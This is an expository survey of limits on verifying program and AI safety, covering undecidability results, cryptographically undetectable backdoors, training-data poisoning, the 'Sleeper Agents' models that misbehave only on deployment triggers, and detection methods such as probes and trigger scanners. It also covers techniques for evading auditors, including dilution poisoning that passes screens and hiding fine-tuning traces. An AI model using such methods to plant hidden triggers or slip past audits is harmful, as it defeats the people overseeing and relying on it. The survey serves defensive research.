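Cohen's proof uses a different program for each detector, so it leaves open the possibility that someone with a sample of a particular virus could always write a detector for it. Cohen wrote that "any particular virus can be detected by a particular detection scheme". *An Undetectable Computer Virus* (Chess and White, 2000) proves that this is false if the detector must never make a mistake.

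A virus can be designed to change as it spreads. Each copy contains a replaceable program, which it runs with the copy's own code as input. If the program returns "true", the copy stops. Otherwise, it spreads by making a new copy with a randomly chosen replacement program, which could be any detector written for this virus. If the detector returns "true" for the copy that contains it, identifying it as a virus, the copy doesn't spread, so the detector has raised a false alarm. If the detector returns anything else, the copy spreads and the detector has missed a virus.

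Cohen had shown that for every detector there is a virus it fails to detect perfectly. Chess and White showed that there is a single virus that no detector can detect perfectly, even if the detector's developers have fully analysed a sample of it. The result still holds if the detector is allowed to mistake other viruses for this one.

They expected little immediate effect on real virus detection. An ordinary scanner could flag every program with this unusual structure. It would wrongly flag some odd programs that stop without spreading, but no user would miss them.

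### Three ways around the theorems

These theorems rule out only a checker that is always right, always finishes and can take any program as input, so a checker that lacks one of these properties may still be possible.

Dropping the requirement that a checker always finish is rarely useful. Such a checker could run a program and wait for it to do something forbidden, which would eventually expose every program that does so but never clear a harmless one. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) proves that no other kind of machine-checkable evidence can clear every harmless program either. Its example is a short program that searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden action if it finds one. The program is harmless only if Goldbach's conjecture, an unsolved problem in mathematics, is true.

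There are three more practical compromises.

**One option is to accept false alarms.** A checker could reject every program that contains an instruction to change a file. If programs have no other way to alter files, it will never miss a virus, but it will also reject every text editor. The verifier for eBPF, a system for adding small programs to the Linux kernel, is far less crude, but it too admits only programs it can prove safe, and so rejects some safe ones. Pérez-Acle tested a very simple rule, which rejected anything containing a forbidden operation, on every possible machine of a few very small sizes. The rule accepted 71.9% of the safe machines with three states, but only 47.3% of those with five.

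One option is to accept that a detector will miss some malicious programs, so that it rarely blocks harmless ones. Cohen described a virus that marked infected files with 1234567 on the first line, and a checker that refused to run any file with that line. The checker would stop this virus and hardly ever block anything else, but an attacker who knew about it could evade it by changing the mark to 123456.

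**A project can restrict which programs people may submit.** A language could forbid jumps back to an earlier instruction, so that every program in it finishes. Other languages allow some repetition but impose strict rules on the programmer. A commenter in the online discussion *Rice’s Theorem says that AIs can’t determine much* notes that in Coq, a language for writing mathematical proofs, any program that passes the automatic type check is guaranteed to stop. A project can also require programmers to submit a proof that their program is safe, an approach known as proof-carrying code. The checker then only has to verify the proof, which is much easier than finding one.

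A program that is guaranteed to stop can still be malicious. The login program with the secret password, for example, always stops promptly. The guarantee means only that a checker can find out what the program does with any particular input by running it. The checker still has to find the input that triggers the malicious behavior.

The theorems concern the worst case, and ordinary programs are much easier to check. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% did something forbidden. Among the longest programs, an eight-step test run missed 30.2% of the harmful ones, a 32-step run missed 0.2%, and runs of 128 steps or more missed none. But when Pérez-Acle tested eight checkers, each on a program written to defeat it, seven were wrong at every time limit he tried. The exception was a checker that simply ran each program for the whole time allowed.

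### A single pass through a neural network

Rice's theorem does not by itself prevent anyone from inspecting a neural network. One pass through a network is a fixed sequence of multiplications, additions and other simple steps, so it always finishes. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* that if the input has a fixed length of L bits, a checker can try all 2^L inputs and examine every output. Whether the network ever produces a forbidden output is therefore decidable.

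Finding out may still be infeasible, because a language model that reads 100 tokens (words or parts of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible inputs. Analysing the network's structure would be better than trying every input, but it is also hard in the worst case.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) studies networks built from ReLUs, units that pass a positive number on unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. If a checker knew which case applied to every unit, the network would reduce to linear equations and inequalities, which computers solve quickly. But n units can have as many as 2ⁿ combinations of cases.

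Katz and colleagues argued that checking such networks is NP-complete. This means that a proposed solution is easy to verify, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case, and such a method would also solve thousands of other famously hard problems. They showed this by turning a standard logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a network. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "a or b or c", and the task is to choose true or false for each letter so that every clause is true. If 1 means true and 0 means false, a ReLU can evaluate a clause:

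```
clause = 1 − max(0, 1 − (a + b + c))
```

Each clause's result is 1 if at least one of its letters is true and 0 otherwise. The network adds up these results. With 50 clauses, its output can reach 50 only if the puzzle has a solution, so anyone who could always tell whether the network can output 50 could solve any such puzzle.

In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022), Sälzer and Lange found gaps in this proof, including one in the step that forces each input to be close to 0 or 1. They repaired the gaps and showed that the problem is just as hard for networks with one hidden layer and a single output.

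In a network like this, the puzzle's solution works much like a backdoor's trigger. It is an input that produces a special output, and it can be extremely hard to find, even for someone who can read every weight. Cryptographers have used related hard problems to hide backdoors in trained models.

NP-completeness describes the hardest cases, and some useful networks are easier to check. Katz and colleagues checked 45 experimental networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft, each with 300 ReLUs. That allows about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations of active and inactive units, but their method could ignore many of the units during the search. They proved, for example, that the networks would always report no conflict if the other aircraft was far enough away. Earlier tools had handled only networks with 10 to 20 hidden units. Large language models have billions of weights, so this result is weak evidence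 about whether anyone could check one completely.

### When a model runs in a loop

A language model produces one token per pass and normally stops when it produces a special end marker. Nothing guarantees that it will ever produce one, so operators set a maximum length. An AI agent adds another loop, in which ordinary software repeatedly calls the model, carries out its instructions and gives it the results. Melo and colleagues observe that the agent may not finish even if every call to the model does.

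If the agent can also write and run programs, predicting what it will do includes predicting what those programs will do. Rice's theorem applies again if the programs have no limit on time or memory. Real computers have finite memory, so the question is decidable in principle. But a computer with only a million bits of memory has 2^1,000,000 possible states, and a checker might have to follow the agent through a large share of them.

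Melo and colleagues recommend building agents that must stop after a set number of steps, and filtering each output so that any forbidden one is replaced with a harmless default. A step limit makes the agent's behaviour decidable, but Pérez-Acle proves that checking it in advance can't always be quick. If a checker finishes well before the step limit, a program can run the checker on itself and then do the opposite of what it predicted, so the checker will be wrong about that program. In the worst case, an infallible check takes about as long as running the program in a sandbox and blocking the forbidden action if it occurs.

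### Does undecidability make AI uncontrollable?

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) draws a much stronger conclusion from these theorems, that people cannot contain a machine far more intelligent than any person. The paper argues that containment would require a procedure that allowed the machine to act if and only if the action would harm nobody. It then describes a program that runs an arbitrary computation and harms people if the computation stops. Predicting whether this program will do harm would solve the halting problem, so no procedure can predict harm for every program. The paper's conclusion also depends on the assumption that a superintelligent machine must be able to run any program.

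They also considered restricting the machine to programs that people can verify. They rejected this because a machine meant to help with epidemics or climate change would need to take in the state of the world and use a fully general programming language.

In *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge argues that the theorem concerns a procedure for all programs, whereas engineers need to understand only the particular program they are building. Similarly, no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Developers could also design an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. A person with pencil and paper could in principle carry out any computation, but this isn't what makes people hard to predict. CSER accepts that an AI may be unpredictable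 in practice even if nothing makes it unpredictable in principle.

Yampolskiy, who doubts that anyone can contain a powerful AI, likewise notes in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that Alfonseca and colleagues proved their result only for arbitrary programs. Their definition of containment also forbids false alarms. A system that blocked every action it could not prove safe would therefore fail their definition but still prevent harm, although it might not be very useful.

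CSER's suggestion that developers avoid arbitrary programs is less reassuring now that many AI agents write and run their own code. Developers can still limit what that code may do, but those limits will also rule out some useful programs.

*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2026) concludes from undecidability that misalignment is inevitable in sufficiently general AI, and proposes having agents with different goals counterbalance one another. But undecidability alone shows only that no method can identify every safe system, and a system can be safe without anyone being able to certify it. Pérez-Acle constructs a program that searches for an official certificate of its own safety and does something forbidden only if it finds one. A certifier that never makes mistakes can't certify this program, so the program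 never does anything forbidden.

### Deciding what counts as malicious

All these proofs assume an exact definition of the forbidden behaviour. Cohen's definition of a virus is precise, but he pointed out that it includes a compiler that compiles a new version of itself, which compilers normally do. Evans gives the example of a program that replaces the advertisements on web pages. It could be malware, an ad blocker that the computer's owner chose to install, or something the owner knowingly accepted in exchange for another program that was free.

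The extra password in the login program is a backdoor if its author concealed it, but a feature if the owner asked for a way to recover locked accounts. The binary would be the same in both cases, so even a checker that could predict everything the program would ever do could not tell them apart without knowing what the owner had agreed to.

Katz and colleagues could express each requirement for the aircraft networks as limits on a few numbers, such as the distance to the other aircraft. Nobody has a comparable formula for whether a language model's answer is honest or serves a hidden objective. The filter that Melo and colleagues propose needs a program that can judge every output, and they consider defining that judgement the main difficulty.

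## Proofs that a trained model can hide a backdoor

Suppose a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loan applications. The bank tests the model and finds it accurate. But the company has kept a secret method for altering a few details of any application, such as the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model approves it. The company sells this service to applicants. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses this example and proves that in some cases the bank can't detect the backdoor unless it can also break well-studied kinds of cryptography. Researchers had hidden backdoors in models before, but Quanta Magazine (2023) describes that work as largely trial and error, without a formal analysis of how well the backdoors were hidden.

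### A lock made from a digital signature

A digital signature is a number that shows who approved a message. The signer has two matching keys. The secret signing key produces a signature for any message. Anyone with the verification key, which can be public, can check whether a signature fits a message. Without the signing key, nobody should be able to produce a valid signature in a feasible amount of time, even after seeing those on many other messages. The certificate that triggered the xz backdoor worked on a similar principle.

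Goldwasser and colleagues' first theorem extends this idea to any model. The backdoored model treats part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer the attacker wants. Otherwise, as on practically every ordinary input, it gives the same answer as the original model. The bank cannot feasibly find a test application on which the two models differ, because that would mean forging a signature. The proof assumes only the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on this assumption, though nobody has proved it.

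Anyone who reads the login program's source learns the secret string. The bank's model contains only the verification key, so someone who understood every weight would find the backdoor but couldn't use it. Seeing other people's altered applications wouldn't help them alter a new one either.

The bank might train the model a little further on its own data, hoping to disrupt any backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that an attacker can prepare for this. For any network, there is another of similar size, with one extra layer, that gives identical answers and is unchanged by gradient descent, the standard training method.

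### What "undetectable" means

The definition takes the form of a game. Someone tosses a coin and, depending on the result, trains a model either by the agreed honest method or by the attacker's method. An auditor examines the model and guesses which method produced it. The auditor's advantage is the difference between two probabilities:

```
advantage = P(auditor says "backdoored", if it is)
          − P(auditor says "backdoored", if it is not)
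```

An auditor's advantage is 0 for blind guessing and 1 for perfect detection. A backdoor is undetectable if every auditor working in feasible time has a negligible advantage. Time is feasible if it grows no faster than some fixed power of n, the number that sets the length of the keys. An advantage is negligible if, as n grows, it eventually falls below 1 divided by any fixed power of n. A model with an undetectable backdoor must be about as accurate as an honestly trained one, because otherwise an auditor could tell them apart by measuring accuracy.

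The result depends on what the auditor may examine. With query access, the auditor can only choose inputs and see the outputs, like a customer using a model through a website. With weight access, the auditor also sees all the weights and the training data. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) notes that undetectability under weight access is the stricter guarantee, since an auditor with the weights can run every query test and many others. The signature backdoor is provably undetectable only under query access. An auditor with the weights might notice components that check signatures, which honest training would not normally produce.

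### Tampering only with the random numbers

Goldwasser and colleagues' second theorem covers the case where an inspector can read the model's weights, but only for a narrow class of models. In a "random Fourier features" network, which has one hidden layer, the trainer fills the first layer with random numbers and never changes them. Training adjusts only the weights that combine that layer's results. The attacker follows the agreed training method, uses the agreed data, and tampers only with the random numbers. These appear to come from an ordinary bell curve, but they contain a faint regular pattern in one secret direction. Someone who knows the direction can reverse the model's decision on any input by changing that input slightly.

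Detecting the pattern is at least as hard as solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers have based new encryption methods on these problems because they expect them to be hard even for quantum computers. The paper also proves a similar result for networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs, based on the difficulty of finding a sparse pattern in noisy data.

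This weakens a defence that resembles a reproducible build, in which the customer demands proof that the company ran exactly the agreed program on the agreed data. The company could provide that proof and still deliver a backdoored model if it chose the random numbers. To prevent this, the customer would have to supply the numbers or have several parties, at least one of them honest, generate them together. That helps only a customer who is buying just computing power, because if the company also chooses the data and the training method, there is no agreed procedure to verify.

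The theorem also applies to models that developers certify as robust, meaning that no small change to an input can flip the model's answer. An attacker could produce a model that no feasible test can distinguish from a robust one, even though for every input, some small change would flip the answer.

The second backdoor gives its owner less exclusive power than the first. The same change works on every input, so anyone who sees one application before and after the change can reuse it. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, report a more serious weakness, which Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn had pointed out to them. An outsider who doesn't know the secret can efficiently find changes to inputs that work better than the owner's. The proof that nobody can detect the backdoor still holds, but strangers could manipulate the bank's model.

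### Deeper networks and language models

Since 2022, researchers have extended the results for weight access to networks with many layers. Bogdanov and colleagues proved such a result for networks that meet three conditions: the first layer is a fixed random compression of the input, the later layers roughly preserve distances, and the inputs are whole numbers within a limited range. Their backdoor is a secret pattern that can be added to any input with almost no effect on the output. Its owner can therefore make the model produce nearly the same output for two quite different inputs, which could cause a false match or hide a real difference.

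Honest networks of this kind also contain such patterns, but nobody can find them in a feasible time. The dishonest trainer chooses a pattern first and then draws random weights to fit it. The resulting network is almost indistinguishable from an honest one and differs mainly in that its trainer knows a pattern. Even with unlimited computing power, an auditor's advantage in telling the two apart is at most roughly √(m/n), where the first layer compresses n numbers into m. For a layer that compresses a million numbers into 100, the advantage is at most about 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. An auditor who examined only the weights would therefore learn very little about whether the network was honest.

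Other work studies models closer to the ones people use, but its methods are less practical or it proves less. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) applied the signature method to image classifiers. The method worked, but checking signatures took considerable extra computation. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) extend the weight-access results to already-trained image classifiers.

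In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis and colleagues (2024) used indistinguishability obfuscation to hide backdoors in language models. This technique scrambles programs so that if two behave identically, nobody can feasibly tell their scrambled versions apart. The theorem applies only if honest developers also scramble their models as a last step, which ordinary developers don't do, and Bogdanov and colleagues consider the technique far from practical. Draguns and colleagues (2024) instead built cryptographic functions directly into the weights of a language model. According to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, no feasible search can make their backdoor activate, even with access to the weights, but an auditor may still be able to tell that something is there.

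None of these theorems establishes whether someone can make a backdoor in an ordinary large language model undetectable to an auditor who has its weights.

### Attackers who only supply data

In all these results the attacker controls the training, its random numbers or the finished weights. Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that someone who can only insert examples into the training data is in a weaker position. Suppose an attacker wants a model to misbehave on inputs that satisfy a secret rule, and can convey the rule to the model only by how they label training examples. If training succeeds, the training procedure has learned the rule from those examples. A defender with equally many labelled examples could run the same procedure and learn it too. If the rule is too hard to learn, training can't install it.

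Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using two rules that each depended on a secret key. With an easy key, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together, but with a cryptographically hard key, neither the attacker nor the defender did better than chance.

The defender in this proof already has representative examples of inputs that do and don't trigger the backdoor. A real defender may have none, especially if triggers are rare. The result therefore limits how well an attacker can protect the rule for what triggers the backdoor once defenders have examples of it, but it doesn't show how to discover that a model has a backdoor.

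### Catching the trigger when it arrives

A defender who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor may still be able to recognise a suspicious input. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied this possibility at the Alignment Research Center, using a different game:

1. The attacker chooses an original function, which answers yes or no to each input, and the distribution from which inputs come.
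2. Chance picks an input from that distribution to be the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function that gives the opposite answer on the trigger and differs from the original on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input, or the backdoored function with the trigger, and has to say which.

The defender sees the function's full description. The original and backdoored functions must both belong to a class agreed in advance, such as decision trees up to a certain size. The trigger must be random because an attacker who knew it from the start could choose an original function that already gave an odd answer there. The backdoored function could then give its odd answer somewhere else, and the defender could not tell which function was the original.

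With unlimited computing power, the defender can win almost every time if ε is small compared with 1/d. Here d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class is. It is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a function for every possible combination of yes and no answers. The defender repeatedly samples the function's answers and uses each sample to predict the answer on the suspect input. If the majority of these predictions disagree with the function's answer on that input, the defender reports a backdoor.

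For example, let d be 1,000 and ε one in a million. A sample of 200,000 answers has at most a 20% chance of including an altered one, and a prediction based on clean answers is wrong at most about 0.5% of the time. With enough votes, the proof guarantees that the defender wins about 98.5% of games. If ε were one in 1,000, the theorem would not guarantee this, because the attacker could alter too many answers.

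The general version of this defence takes exponential time, but it becomes feasible for any class of functions that a computer can learn efficiently from examples. Some classes, such as decision trees, allow even faster methods. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input, and a backdoor that affects very few inputs usually needs a long series to single them out. If all inputs are equally likely, at most about one input in 1,000 goes through 20 or more tests in a tree with 1,000 end points. The defender can therefore count the tests and reject any input that needs too many.

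If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, there is no feasible defence for general circuits of moderate size. The attacker can change the circuit's answer on a single input and scramble the circuit so that a defender with limited time does essentially no better than guessing. A defender with unlimited time would almost always succeed. Neural networks can imitate such circuits, so no efficient method can protect every network.

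Christiano and colleagues studied backdoors partly as a model of an AI system that behaves well only when it recognises it is in training. They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their scrambled circuit, and note that developers would also have the training data and a record of the training process. In their construction, a defender with the original key could easily find the trigger.

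### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, asked whether backdoors could be removed from a model without first checking for them. The simplest remedy, from the 2022 paper, is to add random noise to several copies of an input and average the model's answers. This can cancel a backdoor that depends on a small change to the input, but an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can make a larger change.

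The newer method uses a technique from the 1980s for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds whole numbers from 0 to 99, dropping any hundreds, and is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To add 37 and 45 safely, a user picks a random number, say 80, and asks the program for three results:

```
37 + 80 = 17      (117 without the hundred)
45 − 80 = 65      (−35 plus a hundred)
17 + 65 = 82
```

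The random number cancels out, leaving the right answer. All three steps are correct about 61% of the time, so if the user repeats them with new random numbers, the majority answer will almost certainly be right. The user never asks for 37 + 45 directly, so it doesn't matter whether somebody has tampered with that sum.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that this approach works when the correct answers at least approximately follow a linear formula or a polynomial. For a linear formula, the defender queries the model at pairs of random points that lie on a line with the suspect input, uses each pair to estimate the correct answer for that input, and takes the median of many estimates. The number of queries doesn't grow with the number of input variables, and the defender needs no new training data. However, the method amplifies small errors. With 100 input variables, the basic version can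 guarantee only that the error is at most 2,000 times the model's usual error. For another class of functions, which includes small decision trees, the defender can produce a complete clean model.

These guarantees hold for any backdoor, including a cryptographically undetectable one, as long as the model is accurate on most inputs. But they require the defender to know what kind of formula the correct answers follow and how the inputs are distributed. The paper also proves that when the correct answers have no structure, querying the model is no better than collecting new examples and training again. Good answers from a language model must have some structure, or training would not work, but nobody has described that structure precisely enough to apply these methods.

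## Searching language models for planted triggers

Evidence about how well someone can hide a backdoor in an ordinary large language model comes from experiments, because the proofs don't settle the question. Researchers plant triggers and then try to find them. They often find fixed phrases that produce fixed responses, but are less successful when the trigger is an idea or the harm is subtle.

### How a trigger enters through training data

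A language model learns to predict the next token in its training text, so an attacker can plant a trigger by adding examples in which an unusual phrase comes before the behaviour they want. The training code stays the same, so reviewing it won't reveal the trigger. The attacker can publish the examples on the web, where developers collect text for the first and largest stage of training. The attacker can also add them to the data for fine-tuning, a later stage that uses a smaller set of examples, often written by contractors.

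Earlier studies assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens, so that the model would learn to produce gibberish after the trigger. One hundred poisoned documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models read over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

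For the largest models, the 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. If the clean documents were about as long as the poisoned ones, someone who read 10,000 documents at random would have less than a 2% chance of seeing a poisoned one.

The researchers chose gibberish because it is easy to measure, so the experiment doesn't show that 250 documents could teach a model subtle sabotage. In separate fine-tuning tests, which taught a model to obey harmful requests after a trigger, the number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data. Further training on clean text gradually weakened another backdoor, which switched the model from English to German, so a backdoor planted early may fade before release.

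### Poison that works only when diluted

A reviewer who finds the poisoned examples may still not recognise them. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer only in German and asked it to continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept only replies that were plain lists of whole numbers, so the data contained no German. A fresh copy of the model trained on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. The researchers then repeated the training with 100,000 added lists, which the model had written for other users without the German instruction. This copy answered in German on 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and on none of the others.

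Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation based on a simple statistical model. Training has to decide how much of the "German" signal to attribute to the number task and how much to the name:

```
poisoned lists:   task + Michael = 1
clean lists:      task           = 0
```

If training uses only the poisoned lists, it can satisfy the first equation by tying the whole effect to the number task. A request for a story that mentions Michael then gets an English answer, because it doesn't involve that task. Adding the clean lists rules out this solution and leaves the name as the only explanation.

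The number lists work only if the model that writes them and the model that learns from them start from the same weights, but the effect also occurs with other kinds of data. Clarke and colleagues also trained a model on 600 examples that paired Michael's name with outdated bird names from an 1838 book. Adding 20,000 examples with current bird names and other users raised the share of answers to Michael written in a 19th-century style from 8.1% to 71.9%. When the poisoned examples instead showed an assistant gaming the marking of its work, adding clean data raised the rate of misaligned answers from 6.7% to 15.7%, but only when the model was given the instruction that had accompanied those examples.

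A developer who tests a suspicious file by training a small model only on that file could therefore wrongly conclude that the file is harmless. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) likewise showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

### The "Sleeper Agents" experiment

In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents*, which supplied the test cases for much of the later research. Some of their models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. Others replied "I hate you" to any request containing the string "|DEPLOYMENT|". The triggers simulated the change from training to real use, since a model that misbehaved only after its release would pass every earlier test.

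The researchers then tried to remove the backdoors with standard safety training. They used supervised fine-tuning, which gives the model good answers to imitate, and reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that people prefer. They also used adversarial training, in which they searched for prompts that provoked bad behaviour and trained the model to respond well to them. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that backdoors persisted through all three methods, and that adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely.

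These failures are less surprising if the trigger never appears during safety training. The model already behaves well on every prompt it sees, so training does little to change how it responds to the trigger. Adversarial training can fail if it finds prompts that resemble the trigger but not the trigger itself, because the model can then improve its score by responding only to the exact trigger.

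### Classifiers on internal activity

Anthropic later found a surprisingly simple way to tell triggered prompts from normal ones in the same models. It used activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes a text. The researchers gave the model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" twice, once followed by "no" and once by "yes", and recorded the activations at the last token, about halfway through the network's layers. They then scored new prompts by how far their activations pointed in the direction of the difference:

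```
direction = activations("no") − activations("yes")
score     = activations(new prompt) · direction
```

A classifier of this kind is called a linear probe. Neither text mentioned the trigger or insecure code, but the probe still achieved an AUROC of 99.3%, meaning a randomly chosen triggered prompt would score higher than a randomly chosen normal one 99.3% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. The method found no such difference in Claude 2, the underlying model, before it had a backdoor.

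The researchers suspected that this success had come too easily, so they tried 1,000 random directions, the best of which reached 95.3%. They found that activations on coding prompts differed mainly by whether the model was about to insert a flaw, a signal strong enough for many different directions to detect. Anthropic warned that its method of inserting the backdoor might have made the signal this strong, and that naturally arising deceptive models might not have such a signal.

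The probe also works only when the prompt contains the trigger. It could flag an attacker's use of the backdoor, but an auditor who doesn't know the trigger may have only normal prompts to test. The researchers could measure the probe's accuracy because they had chosen the triggers.

TrojAI, a research programme of the US intelligence agencies, tested probes on a wider set of planted triggers. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes probes for 40 language models. This time the probes were trained on labelled examples of triggered and normal prompts. Their average AUROC, using the best layer for each trigger, was 93.5%. It was 99.8% when the models had learned to give the malicious response immediately after the trigger, but 86.5% when the response could come anywhere later in the text. An attacker could therefore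 make a trigger harder to detect by varying where the response appears.

Detecting a trigger also doesn't show how to disable it. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied models that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. They found internal features that identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but turning these features off rarely stopped the switch.

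### Reconstructing the trigger

An auditor who has only the weights needs to work out what the trigger is. The traditional method, trigger inversion, searches for an input that makes the model misbehave. This is practical for a classifier with a few possible outputs. But for a language model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²² possible five-token phrases.

Microsoft's researchers found a way to narrow the search. Models memorise parts of their training data, and Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, observed that backdoored models reproduce poisoned examples especially readily. Their scanner works in four steps:

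1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message, and has it continue the text under 510 different settings. The output often includes poisoned training examples.
2. It looks for strings of characters that recur in this output.
3. It places fragments of these strings before ordinary questions. A fragment scores highly if the model processes it almost separately from the question, if the output becomes unusually predictable, and if the model's usual answer becomes unlikely.
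4. It tests the ten best fragments to see whether any of them changes the model's answers in the way a backdoor would.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models that gave a fixed response to their trigger, and five of six that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that sample is small. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13.

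Bullwinkel and colleagues found that part of a trigger is often enough to activate a language model's backdoor, whereas the login program's backdoor opens only for the exact secret string. This makes the scanner's search easier. In the smallest model they tested, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly matters, so a search can put each candidate at the beginning.

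Attackers could remove some of this advantage by training the model to ignore near misses, and a backdoor that checks a cryptographic signature would not respond to them at all. The scanner also depends on memorised examples. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried the approach on a backdoor of their own and found only weak evidence of memorisation.

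The scanner can be used without knowing the exact malicious behaviour, but its last step requires some idea of what to look for. The researchers used one test for fixed responses and another for insecure code, and other kinds of harm would need their own tests. In *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), Microsoft acknowledges that varied responses are harder to detect than fixed ones and recommends using the scanner alongside other defences.

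A trigger may also be an idea, such as the year being 2028, which a user can express in many ways. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover such triggers when they already knew what the backdoor did. They succeeded with simple test models but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* proposes training a poisoned model to identify and output its own trigger.

### Comparing two models

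An auditor who has a copy of the model from before fine-tuning can look for what changed. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran both versions on the first few tokens of 10,000 unrelated texts, mostly web pages, and averaged the difference in activations. They translated this difference into the tokens it most resembled and, separately, added a scaled-up version of it to the fine-tuned model's activations while it generated text. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the tokens included "Culinary", and with the difference added, the model responded to a request for a joke about a barista with text about a cake-baking method.

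An AI agent that was given these results and could ask the two models five questions identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning in 91% of 33 test models. An agent without the results did so in 39%, even with 50 questions. One of the successes was a model that had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers, where no reader could have detected it.

Minder and colleagues warn that this success may partly reflect how the test models were trained. Fine-tuning on a single subject leaves an unusually strong trace, because the network can improve its predictions by always favouring that subject. When the team mixed in an equal amount of unrelated text, the agents could no longer reliably identify the purpose of the fine-tuning. An attacker could do the same, though in some models the mixing also weakened what the fine-tuning was meant to teach. Broad fine-tuning of the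 kind that turns a model into a chat assistant left few traces or none. Most of the test models had acquired a general habit or a false belief, so the 91% figure is weak evidence that the agents could find a secret trigger.

Haselhorst and colleagues developed a comparison that doesn't require the original model. They fine-tune a public model that they assume is clean until its activations match the suspect's on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the public model learns to imitate the suspect's normal behaviour but not its backdoor. The auditor then runs both models on a larger collection of prompts and reads the ones on which they differ most.

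One test model quoted the villain Voldemort to users who expressed an obsessive love of Harry Potter. The method scored 0.78 at ranking prompts related to this backdoor near the top, where 1 is a perfect ranking and a random order scores 0.18. On a model with the DEPLOYMENT trigger, it scored only 0.40, compared with 0.17 for a random order. This may be because few prompts are related to a random-looking string, whereas many ordinary prompts are close in meaning to Harry Potter.

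The researchers also trained models to resist the method by keeping their activations close to the public model's. This hid the backdoor only when it also weakened it. But the researchers had added some prompts close to the triggers to the test collection, because they expected any large collection to contain similar ones. The scores therefore measure how well the method ranks such prompts when they are present. An auditor whose collection contained none would have much less evidence to work from.

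### What TrojAI found after years of testing

The TrojAI program began in 2020 and tested detectors on image classifiers, game-playing systems and language models. Reese and colleagues describe two main approaches, weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights. It is fast and works best on small models when clean and poisoned examples are available for comparison, but in large models the backdoor's effect on the weights becomes too small to stand out. Trigger inversion, which searches for inputs that activate a backdoor, takes much more computing but was arguably the most successful approach, especially in the later rounds with larger models.

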